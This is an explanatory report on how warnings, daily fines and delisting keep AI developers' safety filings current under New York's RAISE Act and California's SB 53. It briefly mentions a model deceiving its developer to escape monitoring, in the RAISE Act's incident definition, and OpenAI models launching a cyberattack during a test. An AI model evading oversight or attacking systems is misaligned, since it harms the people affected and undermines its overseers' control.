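# How warnings, recurring fines and delisting are used to keep AI developers' safety filings current

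## Why safety filings go out of date and how regulators respond

AI safety filings are documents in which developers tell a government or the public who they are, how they manage their models' dangers, and what has gone wrong. Companies used to write them voluntarily, if at all, but several governments now require them. California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed, and the European Union, China and South Korea have their own rules.

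A safety filing that was accurate when submitted stops being true when the company trains another model, changes its safety tests, gets a new owner or loses the employee listed as the regulator's contact. Regulators have a fairly small set of tools for getting it corrected: questions and warnings, fines (some of which grow daily), and removal from a list or from the market.

### What developers file and who reads it

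The longest of these documents is the safety declaration, which explains how a developer looks for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it does when it finds them. California and New York call it a frontier AI framework. They require one from every large frontier developer, meaning a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and develops frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the California text, requires the framework to cover, among other things, the thresholds for identifying a potentially catastrophic capability, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using models inside the company. Researchers, journalists, business customers and regulators can read the framework and compare what the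 company promised with what it does. If the framework is out of date, they are checking the company against tests it may no longer run.

A registration is much shorter. It identifies a developer or a model, and its main reader is an official who needs to know whom to call. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points to ordinary company registration as the example to follow. A company names an agent who can accept legal papers, and serving those papers starts a lawsuit or a public enforcement action. A warning sent to a person who left last year does not reach the developer, so the harsher tools all depend on the registration being current.

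Incident reports lose their value faster than other safety filings. New York requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Officials can use such a report to warn others or ask for a fix while the danger lasts. A month later, it is mostly useful as a historical record. The first account of an incident is also likely to contain mistakes, so even a report filed on time may need correcting.

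### Update triggers and four ways to fail

An update trigger is anything that obliges a developer to update a filing. It can be a date, as in California, where a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can be an event, such as the release of a new frontier model, for which California requires a transparency report before or at deployment. It can also be the discovery of an error, such as a registration that lists the wrong owner.

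Each type of update trigger leaves a gap. A yearly deadline allows a document to be almost a year old. An event trigger depends on someone deciding that the event has happened. For modified models, California leaves much of that decision to the developer, whose own framework must describe how it judges whether a modification is substantial enough to report. An error trigger takes effect only once someone finds the error. McKernon and colleagues proposed partly closing the first gap by having developers either update their entries or confirm that they were still accurate twice a year. The confirmation is useful because a company's silence can mean either that nothing changed or that nobody checked.

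Developers can breach filing requirements in four ways, and each poses a different problem for the regulator. If a company never files, the regulator may not know it exists. If it files late, the breach has ended and the regulator only has to decide how much to fine it for the delay. False filings are the hardest to catch because they look like compliance on paper. A company that fails to update its filing has given the regulator information that was once true but is now out of date.

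Laws against lying do not cover outdated filings very well. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest framework does not clearly become a lie by getting older, so the statute needs separate duties. It requires developers to review their frameworks every year, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and comply with the framework as written. The duty to comply covers companies whose practices drift away from an unchanged framework.

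### Persuasion first, with something behind it

Graduated enforcement means responding to a breach with mild measures first and with harsher ones if it continues or is serious. The best-known argument for it is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. At the time, regulators mostly believed in persuading companies, and scholars mostly believed in punishing them. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each group was right about some companies.

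They favor starting with persuasion for largely practical reasons. Persuasion is cheap, while a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish spends more time in court than in mines. Punishment also insults managers who already meant to comply, and it teaches an industry to look for loopholes, which the state then tries to close with ever more specific rules. They add that regulators have to rely on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, a description that fits AI fairly well. Part of the evidence is Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, where some managers agreed to costly improvements although the inspectors never prosecuted anyone. These interviews and observations show that such managers exist, but the authors concede that the nursing-home data cannot show how common they are.

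However, some firms will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who concluded from his wartime work at the US Office of Price Administration that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat of punishment for the 5 percent was credible.

The political scientist John Scholz models regulation as a repeated game in which the regulator plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes the cheating, and forgives once the firm complies again. In his example, a polluting firm spends $2 million a year if both sides cooperate, $1 million if it cheats a trusting regulator, and $3 million if it cheats and the regulator enforces strictly. Cheating therefore saves $1 million once and costs an extra $1 million in each later year of conflict. If a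 dollar next year is worth d dollars today, the later losses add up to d/(1−d) million dollars, which exceeds the $1 million gain whenever d is greater than one half. A firm should therefore comply if it expects to keep dealing with the same regulator, but cheat if it expects to deal with it only once. AI developers are in the repeated game because they file every year and with every new model.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, through persuasion. Above it come the warning letter, the civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. For AI filings the equivalent steps are these:

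- A warning is a notice that the regulator considers a filing missing or wrong. It may come with a cure period, time in which the developer can correct the breach before a penalty applies.
- A recurring penalty is a fine that grows with each day or other period that the breach lasts.
- Delisting removes a developer, model or app from an official register, a published list or an app store.
- Market withdrawal is an order to stop offering a model or system in a territory, whether or not any list is involved.

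Mild penalties work only because severe ones exist, but a severe penalty is nearly useless on its own. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Nobody believes it will do that over a small offence, so small offences go unpunished. They also warn against relying only on "flea-bite fines", which annoy firms enough to end cooperation without frightening any of them. They accuse the US workplace safety agency of this mistake. Their remedy for both problems is to add intermediate penalties to the pyramid, so that the regulator always has a next step it could plausibly take.

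### What the critics say

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) acknowledge the theory's wide influence, then list its weaknesses. The most important one for AI is that escalation is slow. They write that when a breach could lead to catastrophe, escalating step by step may be the wrong response, and the regulator may have to start with its most severe sanction. Escalation can also stall because the agency lacks staff, fears a political reaction, or will not take the next step until it has evidence good enough for the final one. Defenders answer that a fair first approach preserves the goodwill on which voluntary compliance depends, and Braithwaite later accepted that regulators should choose their next step according to the kind of firm they face. For filings, the objection to slow escalation seems wrong when the problem is an old postal address, which can wait while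 the regulator sends two polite letters, but right when a developer has concealed an incident, which probably can't wait that long.

Some threats are too severe to carry out even as a last resort. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, and the same could become true of a widely used AI model if hospitals and government offices depended on it. Adding middle steps to the pyramid helps only up to a point, because a company that can outlast them knows the regulator won't carry out the top one. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, conceded that severe sanctions are expensive and require a capable state. One remedy he proposed was to let whistleblowers inside a company prosecute it themselves and keep 25 percent of the penalty.

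Another problem is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. In an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that regulators were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies, in a single industry, through the same inspectors, many of whom had come from that industry. An office that supervises a handful of AI developers and hires from them would meet all of these conditions.

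Ayres and Braithwaite's answer, which they call tripartism, is to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue. Baldwin and Black report worries about deadlock and about groups becoming shadow regulators that nobody chose. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the scheme underrates how subtly interest groups work, and that its remedies are therefore unlikely to help. Publishing safety filings gives outsiders only some of the information that tripartism would, because California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. It does not give them a seat at the negotiations or a right to sue.

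Baldwin and Black also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that basing penalties on how cooperative a firm is can be unfair, because a cooperative firm that caused great harm may receive a lighter penalty than an uncooperative one that caused little.

The theory of graduated enforcement is best treated as a plausible account of how to order sanctions, with modest evidence behind it. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Chair newsletter 7 January to March 2020* (2020), nobody knew in early 2020 whether graduated enforcement did better on average than the strategies it replaced. For the review that followed, in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), Jeroen van der Heijden started from more than 1,000 journal articles that cite the book and kept 30. Braithwaite is more confident. In *Responsive regulation*, he lists studies as evidence of effectiveness,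 and the one closest to the problem of AI filings is a 2016 study of corporate compliance with disclosure rules.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a firm cares only about money. Let s be what it saves each day by leaving a filing undone, f the daily fine, and p the chance that the regulator catches the breach and collects. Delay pays as long as

s > p × f.

In a hypothetical case, a firm saves $5,000 a day by delaying an update to its safety filing, and the fine is $20,000 a day. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the expected fine is $2,000 a day, so the firm does better by waiting. At 50 percent, the expected fine is $10,000 a day, so the firm should file. The saving equals the expected fine at 25 percent, which is the daily saving divided by the daily fine (s/f).

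This explains what a warning adds, even though it costs the firm nothing directly. Before the letter arrives, the firm may put p at 10 percent. Afterwards it knows that the regulator has noticed, and p moves toward 100 percent. The letter therefore multiplies the expected fine and costs the regulator almost nothing. The date from which the fine runs also matters. If the fine is counted from the start of the breach, the firm risks a fine from the first day. If it starts only with the notice, or after a cure period, the earlier days carry no fine, and a calculating firm will wait for the letter before updating its filing.

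To compare a daily fine with a single capped one, we can keep the saving at $5,000 a day and assume that the firm is certain to be caught. One law imposes a single fine of $100,000, and another imposes $10,000 a day.

| Days without an update | Firm's total saving | Single capped fine | Daily fine, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
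| 100 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 200 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

Under the single fine, the firm breaks even on day 20 and profits from then on. Once it has incurred the fine, each further day of delay saves it $5,000 at no extra cost, so the fine no longer gives it a reason to file. Under the daily fine, the firm loses a net $5,000 for each extra day, however long it has already delayed. A legislature can undermine the daily fine by setting it below the daily saving, which leaves delay profitable, or by capping the total, since further delay adds nothing to the fine once the firm reaches the cap.

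American courts draw a related distinction between fines that coerce and fines that punish. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that contempt fines against a striking union were criminal, so a court could impose them only through a jury trial. The case concerned court orders, not regulatory filings, but it shows why whether a fine counts as coercive or punitive can determine how quickly an authority may impose it.

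The main uncertainty is the size of s. Filling in a form takes a few hours of staff time, so almost any daily fine is enough to outweigh it. A truthful filing can cost far more if it reveals a failed safety test or delays a launch. The formula also leaves out reputation. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives after corporate scandals and found that they cared deeply about the bad publicity even where it had done little damage to profits. A public warning or a delisting may therefore persuade a company that could easily afford the fine to comply.

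### Early proposals for a model registry

Proposals to register AI models came before most of the laws and already included sanctions. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) called on governments to register models slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would lead, at a minimum, to removal from the register, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful.

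That ban on use gives delisting its force, because without it a company could leave the list and go on selling. But the ban also means that even the mildest penalty in the proposal effectively takes a model off the market. An official would hesitate to shut down a popular model over an inadequate description of its training data, and Ayres and Braithwaite's television regulator had the same problem.

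McKernon and colleagues, a group that included Hadfield and worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, filled in some of the missing steps a year later in a report for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. They recommended fining developers a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount per day, depending on how severe and frequent the violations were. They preferred turnover because no fixed sum suits both a small academic team and a giant company. But they relied mainly on customers for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that the models they used were registered, much as banks must verify their clients' identities, and would be fined if they did not. The regulator would then not need a large staff of inspectors. This approach would work best between businesses, since it makes little sense to prosecute every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

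Lawmakers have adopted some of these measures. China requires a filing for many AI services and can order corrections or removal. New York's register, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, combines a daily fine with a published list of filers. However, the section that creates it, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), does not require customers to check the list.

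## New York: a daily fine and a public list of filers

New York's register is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Nobody has paid a fine under the act because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She had already agreed with the legislature to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

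Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the act close to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. But California has no equivalent of New York's register.

Two authorities enforce the act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT runs the register, receives incident reports and can levy the daily fine. The attorney general, Letitia James, can sue for larger penalties. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, James announced a unit to enforce the act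 and named its leader, but she was still hiring its staff.

### The disclosure statement

The register comes from section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. Under the text on the New York State Senate website, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The ban includes development, so a company that trains a model in the state has to file even if it never sells the model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that companies with head offices elsewhere are also covered, because the law applies based on where the model is developed, deployed or operating.

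A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that threshold in 2027 therefore doesn't have to file until 2028. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing never has to file, however powerful its models are.

The short statement lists every name under which the developer does business, its main address, the address of each New York office, and three contacts. The first contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, and the other two are useful when the first one leaves. The act sets no deadline for answering an inquiry.

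The developer must also identify its owners. A private company lists everyone who holds 5 percent or more of it, or who held that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more, and many public companies have none. Legislators may have seen little need for more because federal securities filings already identify the large shareholders of listed companies.

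For now, officials can use the register mainly to find out whom to call at a developer and who owns the company. The developer's statement does not have to include how many models it has, how large they are or what its safety tests found. DIGIT could ask for more, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the frontier model changes, or when the information in the statement materially changes, whichever comes first. Contacts and investors can change many times in two years, so keeping the statement current depends mostly on the duty to report material changes. The section doesn't define "material". It also sets no deadline for renewing after a change, so, read literally, a statement stops being current on the day of the change. By contrast, a developer has 30 days to publish a material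 change to its framework.

Losing the third contact is probably not a material change, but gaining a new 5 percent owner almost certainly is. A private AI company that raises money often might gain such an owner several times between the two-year renewals.

Large frontier developers also pay the operating costs of DIGIT, the office that supervises them. The department divides these costs among them in "pro rata shares", but the section does not define what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies had to pay for it, equal shares would be $1 million each, while shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the biggest company. Either way, the sums could be much larger than the daily fine.

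### Notice, a hearing and $1,000 a day

DIGIT can levy a civil penalty on a developer that operates without a current statement, submits false information or doesn't pay its assessment on time. It must first give notice and hold a hearing. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus an amount equal to any assessment owed.

The notice serves as a warning, and the office is also free to write informally or telephone first. The section includes no cure period. It sets the fine for each day of the failure and does not make the notice the starting point, so the natural reading is that the fine also covers the days before the notice. A developer that files the morning after the notice arrives could still owe money for the earlier months. It could ask for leniency at the hearing, and DIGIT could grant it, because the office "may" levy the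 penalty but does not have to.

The fine also seems to cover a statement that was true when filed but has since gone out of date. The original filing would be hard to call false, but a developer that hasn't renewed it after a material change no longer has a current statement, and so has failed to file one as the section requires. This makes New York's register one of the few parts of American AI law under which a developer can be fined for each day a filing is out of date.

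The fine is small relative to developers' revenue. A developer that ignored the duty for a full year would owe $365,000, which is 0.073 percent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the share falls to 0.00365 percent. The fine would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to reach $1 million, and the two-year renewal would already have been due by then.

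The fine may be large enough for most cases, because a form with names and addresses takes little work to complete and the total has no cap. It is too low where a developer has a real reason to keep something off the form. A private company might willingly pay $365,000 a year to hide a politically awkward investor. DIGIT could not respond by raising the fine, because the section sets a flat $1,000 a day, with no higher rate for larger companies, deliberate concealment or repeated breaches.

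The daily fine applies to missing and false statements. The penalty for unpaid assessments is instead "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which can be read two ways. If that amount is only the debt itself, a company that pays a year late pays nothing extra and keeps a year's interest. If it is added to the debt, the company pays double. The second reading fits the word "penalty" better, but a developer would argue for the first at its hearing.

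### The undefined "large frontier model"

The fine in section 1428 is worded differently from the ban it enforces. The ban covers a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a "frontier model", while the fine applies when "any person" does so with a "large frontier model". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model".

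The sensible reading is that a "large frontier model" is a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. The fine accrues for each day on which an entity fails to file "as required by this section", and the section requires only large frontier developers to file. Two other arguments are possible, but neither is very good. A developer facing a fine could argue that the legislature must have meant only especially large frontier models, and that nobody can be fined until someone says how large. A state lawyer could argue that "any person" includes small developers, or even a hospital that runs someone else's model.

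The wording on geography contains a similar mistake. The ban applies to models in New York "in whole or in part", while the fine provision mentions only models there "in part". A judge probably would not exempt a company because its model ran entirely inside the state. But a company's lawyers will raise these mistakes if they want to slow a hearing down, since delay costs the company little at $1,000 a day.

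### The attorney general's larger penalties

The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Four kinds of conduct by a large frontier developer qualify:

- failing to publish or transmit a document that the act requires, or publishing one that does not comply
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance with its framework
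- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own frontier AI framework

The first item may also cover the disclosure statement. Filing a statement through a portal closely resembles transmitting a document, and the daily fine applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. If a court agreed, a developer that refused to register would risk $1 million in a lawsuit as well as $1,000 a day from DIGIT. The developer would argue that the act uses "file" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for other documents, and that the legislature set a separate fine for this breach. National Law Review correctly describes the two penalties as distinct enforcement provisions, but that doesn't settle whether both can apply to the same breach.

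The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and up to $30 million for each later one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists lower penalties among the changes that lawmakers had promised when Hochul signed the act. The amendments cut both maximums by 90 percent. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent for a first violation, and from 6 percent to 0.6 percent for each later one.

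How much that matters depends partly on how a court counts violations. The act does not specify whether a developer that publishes no framework for 200 days has committed one violation or many. If it has committed only one, the penalty has the weakness of any single capped fine. The attorney general could try suing again over the continued failure, for up to $3 million, but each lawsuit takes time.

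Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must still file the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes.

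The act's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many events that people would want to hear about. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

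Correcting a report is voluntary, since a developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended one. The ban on misleading statements does little to get honest early mistakes corrected, because it has the same good-faith exemption as California's.

| Filing | Who must file | Update trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Two years, transfer of a model, or material change | $1,000 a day, and possibly the attorney general's penalties |
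| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified model | The same, for large developers only |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
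| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours; later amendments are optional | The same, for large developers only |

As the table shows, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general's penalties apply only when "a large frontier developer" fails to do so. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but face no penalty under the act.

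The attorney general also has to find out about a breach before she can sue. A missing framework is easy to spot on a company's website, but it is much harder to catch a developer that quietly stops following its framework, and the most likely witnesses are its own staff. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that James's office has encouraged complaints from AI industry employees. A new research center at Binghamton University will also review companies' frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

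### What the public list can do

DIGIT must maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The section covers this list in one sentence. It sets out no grounds or procedure for removing a name, and no consequence for a company whose name is missing.

It is unclear whether a developer with an outdated statement should come off the list. The list covers developers "who have filed" statements, and a company that filed in 2027 and never renewed has still filed one. But the duty to "maintain" the list suggests that DIGIT should keep it accurate, and the office could reasonably drop lapsed filers or mark them as out of date. Either change would be purely informational, because New York does not use delisting as a sanction. Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a register from which removal would have made a model unlawful to use.

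The section punishes a breach of the ban on operating without a current statement only with money penalties, whereas under a licensing rule an unlicensed business has to close. DIGIT does not approve statements, and the section gives it no express power to reject or suspend one or to order a developer to stop. The attorney general's powers under the act are also limited to money, so a developer that paid $1,000 a day could go on operating illegally.

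Another state law might allow stronger enforcement than the RAISE Act itself. The act leaves existing legal remedies in place, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law has long allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. James could argue that running a frontier model day after day without a statement meets that standard. A judge would more likely order the company to file than to shut off its model, but an order to file would be enough to keep the register current.

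The public list shows which developers have filed, but not which ones are required to. If a company is missing, readers can't tell whether it is breaking the law, falls below the revenue or computing threshold, or has no connection with New York. Private companies often keep both their revenue and their training computation secret. People would notice if OpenAI or Anthropic were missing in January 2027, but a lesser-known developer could stay off the list for a long time before anyone asked why.

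The list could become more informative if DIGIT published more of each statement. The contacts' details are the only part the section forbids it to publish, which suggests that it can publish addresses and owners. The act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from New York's public records law, but not disclosure statements. Journalists may therefore be able to obtain the ownership lists through a records request, unless another exception in that law applies.

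### Guidance without rules

The amended act authorizes DIGIT to adopt implementing rules and to consider further reporting requirements, such as plans for sharing information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the office. By early December 2026 the department appears to have issued guidance but proposed no formal rules. National Law Review's guide, current to late November, mentions no draft rule. It does mention department guidance that summaries of internal-use risks are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and instructions to register by January 1.

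Rules normally settle many of the kinds of questions that remain open about section 1428. DIGIT could define a material change and give developers, say, 15 days to report one. It could also specify when the daily fine starts, how DIGIT divides the assessment, and what happens to a lapsed filer's name on the list, and it could adopt the sensible reading of "large frontier model". It could not raise the $1,000 fine by rule, because the legislature fixed that amount. For now, developers have to guess how the office will use its powers. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson said the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but she did not say how.

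At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the attorney general could also seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. The current act gives no express power to take a model off the market.

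The bill would also cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including wealthy laboratories with no sales. Fines would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could therefore cost $90 million. The maximum daily fine for a first violation would be 1,000 times the daily fine under section 1428. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, which would give one named person a reason to check that they were still true.

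## California: court penalties and the first disputes over OpenAI

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act. In its first eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's models launched during a test, but he seems to have relied on older laws. No penalty under SB 53 has been made public.

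State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators narrowed the new bill too, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This last change mattered within seven months of the law taking effect.

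### What developers must file, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to review its frontier AI framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate". A company that reviews its framework and decides to change nothing has complied, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about the review.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies usually publish with a new model.

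A developer must publish another transparency report only when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. If a company learns six months after a release that the model is more dangerous than it thought, SB 53 does not expressly require it to correct the report. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, OpenAI promises a new model report when the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", but only for models subject to the EU AI Act.

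Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. They matter because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

Frontier developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office, compared with 72 hours in New York. Both states apply the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The report is short and covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

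Starting January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. California has not yet published an official count, since these reports have not begun.

### Up to $1 million per violation, and only through a court

Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer may have to pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to the same four kinds of conduct as in New York, but California has no higher maximum for repeat violations. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and must sue to do so. The Office of Emergency Services receives the filings but cannot fine anyone.

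SB 53 doesn't create a register of developers, a daily fine or a formal warning that gives a company time to fix the violation. Bonta can write to a company before suing it, and would usually have good reason to, but the act doesn't require it. On Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, California has informal letters at the bottom and lawsuits fairly high up, with little in between. A lawsuit is an expensive way to get a company to correct an outdated document, and a developer may reasonably doubt that the state would sue over a small lapse.

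Without a register, officials also have to work out which companies the law covers. Legislators were aware of this difficulty and told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, and to consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

Bonta's office has at least tried to build the expertise it needs. He planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

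The penalty clause also does not list a missed annual review among the things a court can punish. To penalize one, Bonta would have to argue that a framework nobody has reviewed is not a "compliant document", or that the company broke a promise in its framework. The second argument would work against OpenAI, whose framework commits it to an assessment at least once every 12 months, but a developer that made no such promise would be harder to sue.

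Like New York's act, SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer publishes a changed framework 200 days late and a court counts one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which averages $5,000 per day of delay. If the court counts each day as a separate violation, the maximum is $200 million.

The single-violation reading is probably right. The clause refers to a failure to publish a document and does not mention days. It also requires the court to set the amount by severity, so a judge can account for a long delay without counting each day. New York's legislature specified a daily amount when it wanted one. Bonta could point out that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, and argue that a fixed ceiling on the penalty for an endless delay defeats the law's purpose. But judges tend to be cautious about multiplying a penalty by 200 without instruction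 from the legislature.

Violations can still accumulate without a daily count. A developer that sends no quarterly summaries for a year has missed four documents and risks up to $4 million in penalties. The penalties for an outdated framework could also grow with each new model. If the company has replaced the tests that its framework describes, every release under the new tests is arguably a separate failure to comply with it, and the most active laboratories now release several models a year.

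### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project is a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for broken promises. Its first allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The group argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. It based this argument on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older safety policy.

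OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report published with the model, so it clarified the rule outside the framework, when the rule first mattered. It may have been honestly trying to explain an unclear sentence, but a customer who had read only the framework would have expected a different rule.

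In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. The Midas Project made its second allegation in September, which Forlini described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). According to the group, the framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its system cards assigned no tiers to any of them.

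OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability, the framework's highest level. The company called the framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular laws. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

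On the missing tiers alone, OpenAI has a respectable defense, because its framework commits it to less than the allegation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set out three tiers each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. It also described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promised to publish details of its risk assessments when a model launches, but did not explicitly promise to publish each model's tier.

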